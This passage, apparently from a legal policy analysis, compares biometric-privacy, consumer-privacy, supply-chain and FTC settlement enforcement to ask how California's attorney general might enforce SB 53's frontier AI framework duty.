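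Mondaq's *Billion Dollar Liability* used Meta's settlement to warn businesses that collecting biometric data to train AI could break the Texas law. It pointed out that Meta had said it used face data partly to improve its recognition software, and then "paid a massive settlement." The settlement is weak evidence of what the law means, since Meta denied wrongdoing and may have paid for other reasons.

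The legislature soon answered much of the question. Since January 2026, CUBI has exempted the use of biometric data to develop and train AI systems, unless someone uses a system to identify a specific individual. A business that had relied on the settlement to predict the law would have been too cautious about much ordinary training.

### Did private suits make the Illinois law clearer?

Illinois has far more case law than Texas, but a ruling can settle who may sue or how much they can win without clarifying what a company has to do. The table sorts the main Illinois decisions by what they settled, including *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, in which nurses objected to fingerprint scanners on medicine cabinets.

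| Decision | What the court decided | What that clarified |
|---|---|---|
| *Rosenbach* (2019) | A person can sue without any further injury | Who can sue |
| *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) | A company doesn't possess or collect data that stays under the user's control on the user's own device | What the duty covers |
| *Tims* (2023) | Plaintiffs have five years to sue | The deadline |
| *Cothron* (2023) | Each scan without consent gives rise to a new claim | How to count violations, and partly what the duty requires |
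| *Mosby* (2023) | An exemption for health care can cover workers' data as well as patients' | What the duty covers |
| *Clay* (2026) | The limit of one recovery applies to older cases | Damages |

*Rosenbach*, the most famous of these cases, offers little guidance on how to comply. Nobody disputed at that stage that Six Flags had violated the act, so the court had no reason to consider how detailed a notice has to be.

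*Barnett* is much more useful to a company designing a product. Apple's customers argued that it needed a written deletion policy and their written consent because its devices could recognize their faces and fingerprints. The Illinois Appellate Court looked up the ordinary meanings of "possession", "capture" and "collect" and ruled for Apple because the information stayed on each customer's device and the customer could delete it. A phone maker now knows which design features let it avoid these requirements.

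The Texas statute also uses the words "capture" and "possesses". A phone maker sued in Texas could cite *Barnett*, and a Texas judge might find it persuasive. Private suits in Illinois have therefore given Texas lawyers some guidance that Texas cases haven't provided.

Courts are still working out the limits of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which passed in 2008. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that in 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over an eyewear company's virtual try-on tool because the court needed more evidence on whether the act's health care exemption applied.

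Private suits made the Illinois law clearer, but they clarified the duty itself less than the number of cases would suggest, partly because the duty is fairly simple. If an employer never asked its workers to sign anything, there isn't much to argue about except whether the workers can sue and for how much. There would be more to argue about with a promise to act when an AI model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon.

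The amounts at stake also discouraged some defendants from making their arguments in court. JD Supra's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, written from the defendants' side, says that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their settlement demands, especially as a case neared trial. An employer facing a $500 million claim might well pay $2 million to settle even if it thought it had an 80% chance of winning. A judge would then never hear its argument about what the act requires. Large private damages can end a dispute early, much as a negotiation with an attorney general can.

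*Clay* may make that less common. The experts cited in Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) expect it to lower settlement values. Companies could then afford to contest more cases, but lawyers would have less reason to bring them, so the number of rulings could rise or fall.

Court decisions about damages are still useful. After *Cothron* and the amendment, an Illinois employer can estimate what it would owe for collecting fingerprints without consent. A developer can't estimate its penalty under SB 53 for skipping a safety test, because nobody has decided whether violations are counted by test, release or day.

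### Should the attorney general be the only one who can sue?

The main argument for exclusive public enforcement is that it allows restraint. An attorney general can apply one policy across the state, pursue serious violations and ignore an employer that made a harmless paperwork mistake. A private lawyer who earns a share of the damages has a reason to sue that employer and, under *Cothron*, had a reason to count every scan as a separate violation.

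The Illinois record supports this argument. Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) describes settlements as easy to obtain and often worth millions of dollars. Many of the defendants were ordinary employers that used fingerprint time clocks. Texas sued two of the world's richest companies over products with millions of users, but there is no known state lawsuit against Texas employers over such clocks.

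But Texas doesn't show that an exclusive enforcer will use its position to explain the law. The attorney general's policy is consistent, but the guidance largely repeats the statute's instructions to use "reasonable care" and to delete data within a "reasonable time".

Private lawyers' incentives can also affect public enforcement. Texas's legal team against Meta included Keller Postman, a firm that usually represents private plaintiffs. Hiring such a firm is a sensible way for a state with limited staff to take on a huge company. But if the state pays the firm a share of the recovery, the firm gains from a large settlement just as it would in a class action.

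The main criticism of leaving enforcement to the attorney general is that violations go unpunished. The digital rights group EFF argues that Texas has steep penalties "but little enforcement" and that consumers need their own right to sue. EFF isn't neutral, since it filed a brief supporting the Rosenbachs around 2018, when their case was before the Illinois Supreme Court. But Texas has brought two lawsuits in more than 17 years, which fits EFF's description.

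The threat of a $25,000 penalty may have led some companies to comply, so a small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that many broke the law. In Illinois, too, the first well-known BIPA suits came late, in 2015, about seven years after the act passed, when facial recognition had become common in consumer products. The technology's late spread must also explain part of Texas's long delay in suing.

Texas did not sue Facebook over Tag Suggestions until after the feature was gone, although private plaintiffs were publicly suing over it by 2015 and a federal judge had issued rulings in their case by 2018. If Texas was right that Facebook committed billions of violations, its attorney general left a very large breach unaddressed for years.

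On this evidence, the objection that attorneys general enforce too little is stronger than the argument for giving them exclusive control of enforcement. The worst problems in Illinois came from multiplying fixed damages by every scan. The legislature could have avoided most of them by limiting each person to one recovery from the start, which would have preserved the private right to sue and the chance of rulings like *Barnett*.

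### Why the comparison only goes so far

A fingerprint clock records who used it and when, so a lawyer can find thousands of people with identical claims, each worth at least $1,000 if the employer was negligent. When a developer skips a safety test, no similar record identifies people with claims. The risk may be spread across the whole public and may never cause an injury.

In *Rosenbach*, the plaintiff could sue without showing further injury because Illinois's biometric privacy act gave him a personal right to control his thumbprint. But the framework duty protects the general public, so a legislature that wanted private enforcement would have to decide who could sue, since standing is already a serious obstacle for watchdog groups that try to use other laws.

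There are also far fewer AI developers than businesses that scan fingerprints. BIPA applies the same rules to most private companies in Illinois, so the same disputes kept arising until some reached the appellate courts. Only a handful of developers are subject to the penalties in SB 53, and each writes its own framework. A ruling on what one company meant by "meaningful" might not apply to a competitor that wrote "substantial". Even with a private right to sue, California would probably get fewer widely useful rulings than Illinois did.

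Texas is also an imperfect guide to how an attorney general would behave. The state could seek up to $25,000 for each of billions of alleged violations by Meta, an almost unlimited penalty, yet it took 13 years to bring its first biometric privacy case. California's attorney general could probably seek far less over a few skipped safety tests, so the office has less financial reason than Texas had to bring a difficult case.

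AI safety, however, gets much more public attention than fingerprints did in 2009. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, so its attorney general is unlikely to ignore the industry for a decade. But that suit relied on older laws, so it may not produce a ruling on the framework duty.

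## Two older California laws left mostly to public enforcers

How often an attorney general enforces a law can depend as much on the law itself as on who holds the office. Since 2022, California's attorney general has settled nine cases under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which lets people stop businesses from selling their personal data. The same office has brought few cases under the Transparency in Supply Chains Act, which since 2012 has required large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about forced labour among their suppliers.

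### Who enforces the privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect in January 2020. Consumers can sue under it only over certain data breaches that result from poor security, and they cannot use violations of its other provisions as the basis for claims under other laws. If a company keeps selling a customer's data after she has told it to stop, she can complain to the state but cannot sue the company under the act.

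Until 2023, a business that received a notice of violation had 30 days to fix the problem before the attorney general could sue. By August 2022 the office had warned more than 100 companies, and Bonta said the "vast majority" had complied, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). Those disputes were resolved without a judge, but the California Attorney General published examples of the notices so other businesses could see what conduct had drawn a warning.

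The attorney general now shares enforcement with the California Privacy Protection Agency, which also writes the act's regulations. The agency's board can fine a company by issuing its own order. The agency announced its first enforcement actions in 2025, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). In November 2026 it announced four actions in ten days, against FedEx, Hertz, the clothing company Filson and the vehicle maker Polaris. The penalties listed in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy's Four November Opt-Out Actions* (2026) total about $5.7 million for California, a quarter of what the attorney general has won in his nine settlements.

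### Nine settlements in four years

The California Attorney General's *Privacy Enforcement Actions* describes the first six CCPA settlements as stipulated judgments, another name for consent judgments. *Favoring Compliance Over Fines* (Manes, 2026) notes that Disney's settlement took the same form, without a trial or an admission of liability. Hunton's *California AG Announces $1.8 Million Settlement with Lyft for CCPA Violations* counts the latest settlement, with the ride-hailing company Lyft, as the ninth.

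| Company and date | What the attorney general took the act to mean | Penalty | Main conduct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora, August 2022 | Letting trackers collect customers' data in return for analytics or advertising benefits is a sale | $1.2 million | Disclose sales, obey browser opt-out signals, review vendors, report for two years |
| DoorDash, February 2024 | Trading customer data through a marketing cooperative is a sale | $375,000 | Review vendors' contracts and technology, report every year |
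| Tilting Point, June 2024 | A game company needs parental consent to sell young children's data, even if it misconfigured its software by accident | $500,000 | Use neutral age screens, check outside software |
| Healthline, July 2025 | Sharing article titles that suggest a diagnosis uses data for a purpose readers wouldn't expect | $1.55 million | Stop sharing such titles, fix opt-outs, audit advertising contracts |
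| Sling TV, October 2025 | An opt-out must be easy to use, and a cookie menu is no substitute | $530,000 | Put an opt-out in television apps, offer children's profiles with targeted advertising off |
| Jam City, November 2025 | A company that collects data through its apps must offer the opt-out there | $1.4 million | Add opt-outs to its games, get consent before selling the data of 13- to 15-year-olds |
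| Disney, February 2026 | A logged-in customer's opt-out covers every device and service on the account | $2.75 million | Apply opt-outs across the account, update the attorney general on progress |
| General Motors, May 2026 | A company can't keep driving data longer than it needs and then sell it for another purpose | $12.75 million | Stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, delete stored data |
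| Lyft, October 2026 | Sending app users through several links and a second login is an illegal barrier to opting out | $1.8 million | Add an opt-out to the app, tell Californians about it |

The penalties total about $22.9 million, and General Motors owes more than half of that. Local prosecutors joined two of the cases, the Los Angeles city attorney against Tilting Point and four district attorneys against General Motors.

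The California Attorney General's demands have become more detailed. Lowenstein Sandler's *CCPA Enforcement Actions* (2026), which covers the first seven settlements, describes a shift from asking whether a company offered an opt-out to asking whether it worked. Disney offered three ways to opt out, but a customer's choice to turn off data sales in one streaming app could apply only to that service, and often only to that device. The office's *California Won't Let It Go* says the right to opt out applies "wherever and however a business sells data".

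The Healthline and General Motors cases are closer to a dispute over an AI framework because they concern a vague standard. Under the CCPA, a business may use personal data only for purposes consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations. Healthline, a health website, had told advertisers which articles identifiable people were reading, including "You've Been Newly Diagnosed with MS. What's Next?" The company agreed to stop sharing titles that suggest a diagnosis, according to the California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). It is clear enough that this covers an article addressed to people with multiple sclerosis, but less clear whether it covers one about chronic headaches, and no judge had to decide which titles count.

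General Motors sold driving and location data to two data brokers and reportedly made about $20 million from it nationwide. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy*, the company's internal privacy programme required it to tell customers how it would use their data, but it made the sales without telling them. A framework case could easily involve a similar breach of a company's own rules. Investigators also concluded that the sales had not raised Californians' insurance premiums. The office still sought its largest CCPA penalty, which is encouraging for enforcing a framework duty that a developer can break without hurting anyone.

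The office has also used the "reasonable expectations" standard without settling or suing. In January 2026 it wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels about surveillance pricing, which means using personal data to set a price for each customer, and suggested that the practice "may" break the act. A supermarket that receives such a letter has to weigh the revenue from surveillance pricing against the risk of an enforcement action.

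### How Sephora's trackers became a "sale"

Suppose a shopper adds prenatal vitamins to her basket on the website of Sephora, a cosmetics retailer. Sephora has allowed an outside company's software onto the site, and it records her choice, her type of computer and perhaps her location. The company can add this to a profile of her. In return for the data, Sephora gets free or discounted analytics and better-targeted advertising rather than cash.

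The CCPA's definition of a sale covers disclosing data for money "or other valuable consideration". In his complaint against Sephora, quoted by Inside Privacy, Bonta alleged that trading customers' data for analytics or advertising options was a sale. He accepted one exception, for a vendor whose contract makes it a "service provider" that handles the data on the retailer's behalf.

If the trade was a sale, Sephora had to tell customers about it and let them opt out. It also had to obey the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting people use to tell every website they visit not to sell their data. Bonta alleged that Sephora did none of this and failed to fix the problem within the 30 days allowed.

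Sephora had a strong reason to settle. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022) noted that the office counted violations by ignored browser signals and by customers' visits after the 30 days ran out. At the act's maximum of $2,500 per unintentional violation, 480 violations would have been enough to reach the $1.2 million that Sephora paid, and a national retailer could pass that number quickly.

Sephora could have argued that shoppers who accepted cookies in a banner had directed it to share their data, since a disclosure that a customer directs a business to make isn't a sale. The law firm Faegre Drinker doubted that the attorney general would accept this, because the settlement didn't include a cookie banner as a way to comply. But other companies can learn from this only what the office would accept, and a court might have been more sympathetic.

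Judge Richard Ulmer signed the San Francisco Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) on the day Bonta announced the deal. The parties had agreed to it "without trial or adjudication of any fact or law", and both waived the right to appeal. Its definition of a "sale using online tracking technology" adopts Bonta's view that analytics and free or discounted services can count as payment. The judgment requires Sephora to notify customers "to the extent" that it sells their data, but never finds that Sephora sold any.

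For each company that receives its customers' data and isn't a service provider, Sephora must follow the act's rules on sales, sign a contract that makes the company a service provider, or stop sending it the data. Sephora had to report its choices to the attorney general for two years. The office promised to keep those reports confidential as far as the law allows, so a competitor that uses the same analytics tool can't look up which choice satisfied the office.

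Lawyers who advise other companies still took notice. Kelley Drye's *California Attorney General's First CCPA Settlement* warned that the complaint and order together "entrench a sweeping view of sales". It quoted the complaint, in which Bonta described a "straightforward" rule that a company sells data when it makes the data available to third parties and benefits from doing so.

Bonta relied on a similar view against DoorDash, a food delivery company. DoorDash had given customers' names, addresses and order histories to a marketing cooperative whose members could advertise to one another's customers. It received that chance to advertise in return, but no money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with DoorDash* (2024) asserted without qualification that this "is a sale under the CCPA". DoorDash settled too, so the office had applied the broad reading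 twice without having to defend it in court.

By December 2026, Fox Rothschild's *What Did CPPA Enforcements In November 2026 Require For Opt-Outs?* (2026) told businesses with analytics or marketing trackers that they "likely do 'sell or share'" personal information. An amendment in force since January 2023 lets consumers opt out of businesses sharing their data for targeted advertising across different companies' websites, as well as selling it, even if the business gets nothing in return for sharing. Whether free analytics count as payment therefore no longer matters for that kind of advertising, though it still matters for a tracker that a business uses only for analytics.

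None of the nine cases tested the Sephora reading, because all nine companies settled. A company could still challenge that reading in court by refusing to settle or by contesting a fine from the privacy agency. But four years after the Sephora settlement, many businesses have probably already paid to comply, so they have less to gain from a ruling against it.

### A disclosure law without a penalty

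The Transparency in Supply Chains Act applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in California and have more than $100 million a year in worldwide receipts, according to Arnold & Porter's *California AG Renews Focus on Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2015). Such a company must post a statement on its website about whether, and how far, it does five things:

- checks its supply chains for the risk of trafficking and slavery
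- audits its suppliers
- makes direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with the relevant laws
- holds employees and contractors accountable for meeting its standards
- trains its staff

A company doesn't have to act in any of these areas, but it must still post a statement, which can simply admit that it has taken no action, according to Kelley Drye's *California Enforces Transparency in Supply Chains Act*. Like SB 53, the act makes companies describe their own precautions, but SB 53 also makes a large developer follow what it has written.

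The only remedy under the act is an injunction, and only the attorney general can seek one. If a clothing chain posted nothing for ten years, the attorney general could get an order requiring it to post the required statement, but couldn't collect a penalty for the missed years. The chain would face punishment only if it then disobeyed the order.

The office's best-known attempt to enforce the act came in 2015, under Attorney General Kamala Harris. The California Attorney General's *Letter re California Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2015) gave companies 30 days to send links to their statements or show that the law didn't cover them. Replies were voluntary, according to Mondaq.

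*California Enforces Supply Chain Disclosure Law* (Navarro, 2015) reported that more than 1,700 companies got the letter. MSK's *California Transparency in Supply Chain Act Update* reported about 100 letters, sent to companies chosen from roughly 1,700 that had described themselves as retailers or manufacturers in their state tax filings. MSK's figure seems more likely because its account explains where the larger number came from.

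Harris also issued a guide that month recommending ways for companies to develop and refine their disclosures, according to CalChamber's *Attorney General Issues Guide for Complying with Transparency in Supply Chains Act*. A guide is more useful to companies than a private letter, but they faced no penalty for ignoring it.

Arnold & Porter called the letters an apparent "precursor to enforcement action". But two years later, Faegre Baker Daniels wrote in *What Retailers Need to Know* that the attorney general had "filed few cases under the statute".

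Some private plaintiffs tried to fill the gap by relying on the act in claims under the UCL and other consumer statutes, since the act preserves remedies under other laws (Faegre Drinker, 2017). In *Barber v. Nestlé USA* (2015), buyers of cat food argued that Nestlé should have told them that forced labour might have been used to produce the fish in it. A federal judge in California dismissed the case because the legislature had already decided, in the Supply Chains Act, what large companies must disclose about forced labour. The ruling helped companies, but it at least explained how the act affects other duties to disclose.

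### Why the office used one law more than the other

The difference in remedies probably explains most of it. A privacy case can bring in a penalty for each violation, and the money goes into a Consumer Privacy Fund meant to offset what the courts and the attorney general spend on the act. A successful supply chain case ends with the company posting a statement on its website. Few companies would fight hard to avoid that, so a letter might achieve as much as a lawsuit for much less money. So the small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that most companies ignored the law.

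Ease of detection explains less than it seems to, because someone with no technical training could check a list of companies for missing supply chain statements faster than an engineer could test opt-outs. It is harder to work out which companies the act covers, and in its letter the office in effect asked companies to say whether they were covered.

An investigator may need a retailer's internal records or a trip abroad to prove that it falsely claimed to audit its factories. Privacy investigators, by contrast, can turn on the browser signal, visit a website and see whether trackers still collect data, then repeat the test on dozens of other sites. A single review of streaming services, which Bonta announced in January 2024, led to the settlements with Sling TV and Disney. Lyft's settlement came from a review of location data that began in March 2025.

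The privacy act also has an advantage in staffing. The Sephora judgment lists a Privacy Unit within the attorney general's office, and the separate privacy agency supported the General Motors investigation. Lawyers who have learned how trackers work can use that knowledge in the next case. But staffing is partly a result of the remedies, since hiring specialists is easier to justify for a law that produces penalties.

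Public interest also favours enforcing the privacy law over the Supply Chains Act. Almost everyone in California uses apps and websites, and press reports about carmakers and insurers helped prompt the General Motors investigation. Most workers the Supply Chains Act is meant to help probably live outside California and can't vote for its attorney general. The office's enforcement record doesn't reflect the seriousness of the harm, since forced labour is far worse than a hidden opt-out link.

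### What the framework duty shares with each law

| | Privacy act | Supply Chains Act | Framework duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcer | Attorney general and a privacy agency | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Remedy in the act | Penalties and orders | Injunction only | Penalty only |
| Official guidance on compliance | Binding regulations | A guide from 2015 | No power to write binding rules |
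| What outsiders can see | Whether an opt-out works | Whether a statement exists, but rarely whether it is true | Whether documents exist, but rarely whether the developer followed them |

SB 53's penalty makes it more like the privacy act. Three of the nine privacy settlements were for less than the $1 million a developer could owe for a single violation of SB 53, so the office is willing to pursue sums that small. But those cases took relatively few resources to investigate, and each helped the office prepare the next. A case over a skipped biological weapons test would require the office to understand a particular model and a framework it may never have read closely.

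The framework duty is closer to the Supply Chains Act in what outsiders can see. Anyone can notice that a developer hasn't published a framework, but it is much harder to discover that testers cut an evaluation short or that managers chose a convenient reading of "meaningful". The first SB 53 penalties will therefore probably concern missing or plainly false documents, unless an employee brings the attorney general's office evidence of a less visible violation.

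The office could borrow a method from both laws by sending every large developer the same questions. It might ask each one which tests its framework required before its latest release, which of them it ran and when. Because SB 53 covers so few companies, this would take far less work than a review of online retailers. SB 53 doesn't oblige developers to answer, so the office would have to subpoena any that refused.

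SB 53 also has no second public enforcer like the privacy agency. The agency was able to fine FedEx and Hertz whether or not the attorney general had noticed their trackers or had time to sue.

An attorney general enforcing SB 53 would also have to work faster than the office did against DoorDash. DoorDash gave its customers' data to the cooperative in January 2020 and settled in February 2024. If SB 53's one-year limit runs from the violation, an investigation that took as long would end about three years too late to seek a penalty, unless the developer had agreed to extend the deadline.

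## Federal Trade Commission privacy settlements as a substitute for case law

California's privacy settlements follow a federal pattern. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection and competition law, has policed companies' privacy practices almost entirely through settlements. Many of its cases held companies to their own privacy policies, and these cases are the closest precedent for enforcing an AI developer's own framework.

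### How a privacy policy became enforceable

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not mention privacy. When websites began collecting personal data in the 1990s, the FTC encouraged companies to write their own rules, partly because it feared that regulation would stifle online business. It then treated a broken promise in a privacy policy as a deceptive practice. To prove deception, it had to show that the company was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions.

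The FTC had little competition from private plaintiffs, and Section 5 gives consumers no right to sue. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) recounts that customers who sued for breach of contract usually lost, because judges ruled that a privacy policy wasn't a contract or that the customer had no provable loss.

The case against the drug company Eli Lilly looks most like a future framework case. The company had promised to protect the privacy of people who used its Prozac website, but an employee's email to 669 people disclosed personal information. The FTC alleged that Eli Lilly broke its promise by failing to take proper precautions, not by the leak alone. It said the company had given the job to someone with no experience of the program involved, hadn't properly trained or supervised that person, hadn't tested the program before using it, and had broken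 some of its own written policies. A developer that promised careful testing and assigned it to an untrained employee would be in a similar position.

A company could avoid this kind of case by promising nothing, since most companies had no duty to publish a privacy policy. SB 53 removes that option for large developers. It also makes failing to follow the framework a violation in itself, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was likely to believe the promise.

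### More than 170 complaints and one judicial opinion

Solove and Hartzog counted just over 170 privacy complaints by the FTC since 1997, about ten a year. Of the 154 they reviewed, all but six came with a settlement. Only one case had produced a judicial opinion, a federal appeals court's ruling against Accusearch, a company that sold confidential records. Cases against the hotel company Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD were still undecided.

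Despite this, the two law professors argued that the settlements were "functionally equivalent to a body of common law", the kind of law that judges build up case by case. Their argument rests on how the FTC and companies' lawyers use the settlements:

- The FTC publishes its complaint and the settlement together, so readers can see both the alleged conduct and the remedy.
- It reuses terms. Google's 2011 order required a "comprehensive privacy program" with outside assessments, and Facebook's order soon repeated the language. More than half of the orders had parts that lasted 20 years.
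- Its staff cite earlier complaints and orders in internal memos when they propose a new case.
- Lawyers in private practice study each settlement and advise clients to avoid the conduct that led to it. Chris Wolf, then head of a large firm's privacy practice, said he read every order as soon as the FTC issued it.

Toby Levin, a former senior attorney at the FTC, told Solove and Hartzog that the agency might wait to see whether an order received the national attention it wanted. If the order didn't, the FTC could bring more cases or send warning letters to companies with the same practice. The FTC therefore chose some cases to send a message, which made sense for an agency whose privacy division had about 45 people.

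The FTC also had no practical way to write general privacy rules. It abandoned its general rule-making process after Congress added procedural hurdles in 1980 (Szoka, 2014). California's attorney general would have a similar reason to signal its expectations through settlements, because SB 53 gives the office no power to write rules. New York has less need for this substitute, since its DIGIT office can adopt rules under the RAISE Act.

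### What a settlement leaves untested

Like a state settlement, an FTC consent order binds only the company that signs it. The FTC isn't strictly required to follow its earlier orders, although Solove and Hartzog found very few inconsistencies.

The number of settlements also doesn't show that the FTC's interpretations were correct. A company usually paid nothing for a first violation of Section 5 and didn't have to admit one, whereas a trial would have been expensive. Courts at the time also deferred heavily to the FTC's interpretation of its statute. So even a company with a good defence could reasonably settle.

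Companies risked fines mainly after they had signed an order, when a later breach could cost up to $16,000 per violation. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating its order. This was the FTC's largest privacy fine at that point and equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue.

The choice of cases matters even more for the framework duty. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, said that staff "wouldn't bring a close case" over data security. If that was the general practice, the settlements mostly identify conduct that was hard to defend. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was a close case, because OpenAI and its critics read the same clause differently. An attorney general who followed the approach Vladeck described would probably not pursue that dispute, and would instead pursue a developer that had published no framework.

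The FTC could also settle with a small company on harsh terms and then present those terms as the standard for everyone. Solove and Hartzog acknowledge this risk but reply that the agency had pursued the largest internet companies too. Their reply addresses the concern about bullying small companies, but it does less to address the lack of testing in court, since Google and Facebook also had reasons to settle.

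A settlement can even weaken a clear promise. The online toy shop Toysmart.com promised never to share customers' information with a third party, then went bankrupt. The FTC accepted a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the data to another company. Commissioner Swindle dissented, writing that "'never' really means never". Few promises in an AI framework are that clear, and an attorney general could give one up just as easily when negotiating a settlement.

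Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek argued in 2014 that the agency should issue formal guidelines instead of developing law through settlements. Their article mainly concerned competition law, but it also responded to Solove and Hartzog, according to PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*.

State settlements have fewer safeguards than the FTC's. FTC commissioners vote on each order, can publish dissents, and normally take public comments for 30 days before making the order final. An attorney general decides alone, and although a judge has to sign a consent judgment, the judge in the Sephora case signed it on the day the attorney general announced the deal.

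### Wyndham: past complaints helped more than past settlements

Hackers broke into Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained payment card information from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that the company's poor security was unfair and that its privacy policy was deceptive. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss both claims, lost, and appealed only on unfairness, so the appeal didn't concern the company's promises.

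In the Third Circuit case *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that it had not received fair notice because the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. Under the Constitution's fair notice requirement, the government can't punish someone under a law too vague to show what it prohibits. Judge Ambro rejected Wyndham's argument.

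His reasoning depended on who was interpreting the law. When courts defer to an agency's interpretation, companies are entitled to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". But Wyndham had insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference, so the judges would interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. That notice was sufficient if the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and companies were "not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

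This was not a close case on the alleged facts. The FTC said Wyndham had no firewall at all at critical points, not just weak ones. One hotel system reportedly used "micros" as both its user name and its password. Ambro wrote that after the second attack, the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear".

He then considered what Wyndham could have learned from the FTC's earlier work. A 2007 guidebook had recommended many of the missing precautions, although it didn't say that the law required them. The FTC had also filed four or five relevant complaints before the first attack. In one, against the payment processor CardSystems Solutions, every allegation closely matched one the FTC later made against Wyndham. A company could use such complaints to see that its own security might be illegal, even though no judge had ruled on them.

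The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what the law specifically required, because companies admitted no liability in them and the orders mainly set out what a company had to do in future. The ruling supports only part of Solove and Hartzog's thesis, since companies got useful notice of the statute's requirements from the published accusations but little from the negotiated terms.

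In state enforcement, a detailed complaint is more valuable than a detailed settlement. Suppose an attorney general alleges that a developer tested an early version of a model, kept training it for three weeks, and released it without another test. Competitors can compare that account with their own practice. They would learn almost nothing if the office instead accepted an assurance that the developer will "strengthen its testing programme" and published no account of what went wrong.

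Ambro doubted it was fair to expect ordinary companies in 2008 to read FTC complaints. A large AI developer could hardly make the same argument about complaints under SB 53, because its lawyers would read any such complaint the day it appeared.

### LabMD: why "reasonable" security was unenforceable

LabMD, a cancer detection laboratory, contested the FTC's case to the end. An FTC administrative judge ruled for the company, but the commissioners overturned that decision in 2016. Their order required LabMD to "establish and implement, and thereafter maintain" a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*.

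In June 2018 the federal appeals court threw out the order because it didn't require LabMD to stop any specific practice. Instead, it required the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", in the words quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*. Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order* explains that the court assumed LabMD's poor security had been unfair, so the ruling didn't depend on the company's conduct being lawful.

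The problem would have emerged if the FTC had later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, because a judge would have had to decide whether each password rule or software update was reasonable. Ropes & Gray, which represented LabMD, describes this in *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018) as putting a trial court in charge of overhauling the company's data security.

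Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained similar requirements, and concluded that the ruling put their enforceability in question. The FTC had repeated this wording for years, and lawyers had treated it as a guide to the law, but the first company to challenge it in a federal appeals court won.

An order to "comply with your frontier AI framework" could fail for the same reason if the framework is vague. A judge can tell whether a developer kept a promise to have outside experts test every model before release, but an order to keep a promise of safeguards "appropriate to the level of risk" would be about as vague as the one against LabMD. The developer could also change its obligations under the order by revising the framework.

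An attorney general could avoid both problems by writing the required act into the order. The order could bar the developer from releasing a model until outside experts finish specified tests on the final version. But the judge or the parties would first have to decide what the developer should do.

LabMD doesn't bind California's courts, and it limits orders rather than penalties. SB 53 already requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the attorney general can seek a penalty without getting an order first. A court following both appeals decisions could penalize a developer for breaking a vague promise but refuse to issue an order that repeats the promise's wording.

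### The Rytr order lasted a year

The FTC can also abandon a settlement without going to court. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of offering a tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool gave customers the means to deceive people and that offering it was unfair. Rytr settled, and on 16 December the commissioners approved an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson.

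By the following December, Ferguson chaired the FTC. He and Mark Meador were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They set the order aside on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI* notes that this was the FTC's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan. The July 2025 plan directed the agency to review all its orders and change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

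The commissioners gave a legal reason as well as a political one. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025), they wrote that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. It didn't allege that anyone had published a fake review made with the tool, or that Rytr knew customers would use it to deceive people. The tool could also produce an honest first draft for a customer to edit.

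Those objections are serious, and a judge might have accepted them if Rytr had fought the case in 2024. Instead, the company settled and spent a year under a ban that the agency later said the law did not support. The settlement therefore shows what a defendant would accept rather than what the law required. But no judge has ruled that the 2025 commissioners were right, so a later commission could return to the earlier view.

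The order was easy to cancel. The FTC Act lets the commissioners set aside an order when they decide that the public interest requires it. They would normally have had to give Rytr notice and 30 days to respond, but the company agreed to the cancellation and waived both. If an appeals court had upheld the theory behind the ban, the commissioners could still have released Rytr from the order, but they couldn't have overturned the precedent.

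The reversal left the FTC's older approach to broken promises in place. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool, not what the company had promised. The commissioners said that companies that deceive consumers about their AI should still face enforcement, and cited the agency's order against DoNotPay as an example.

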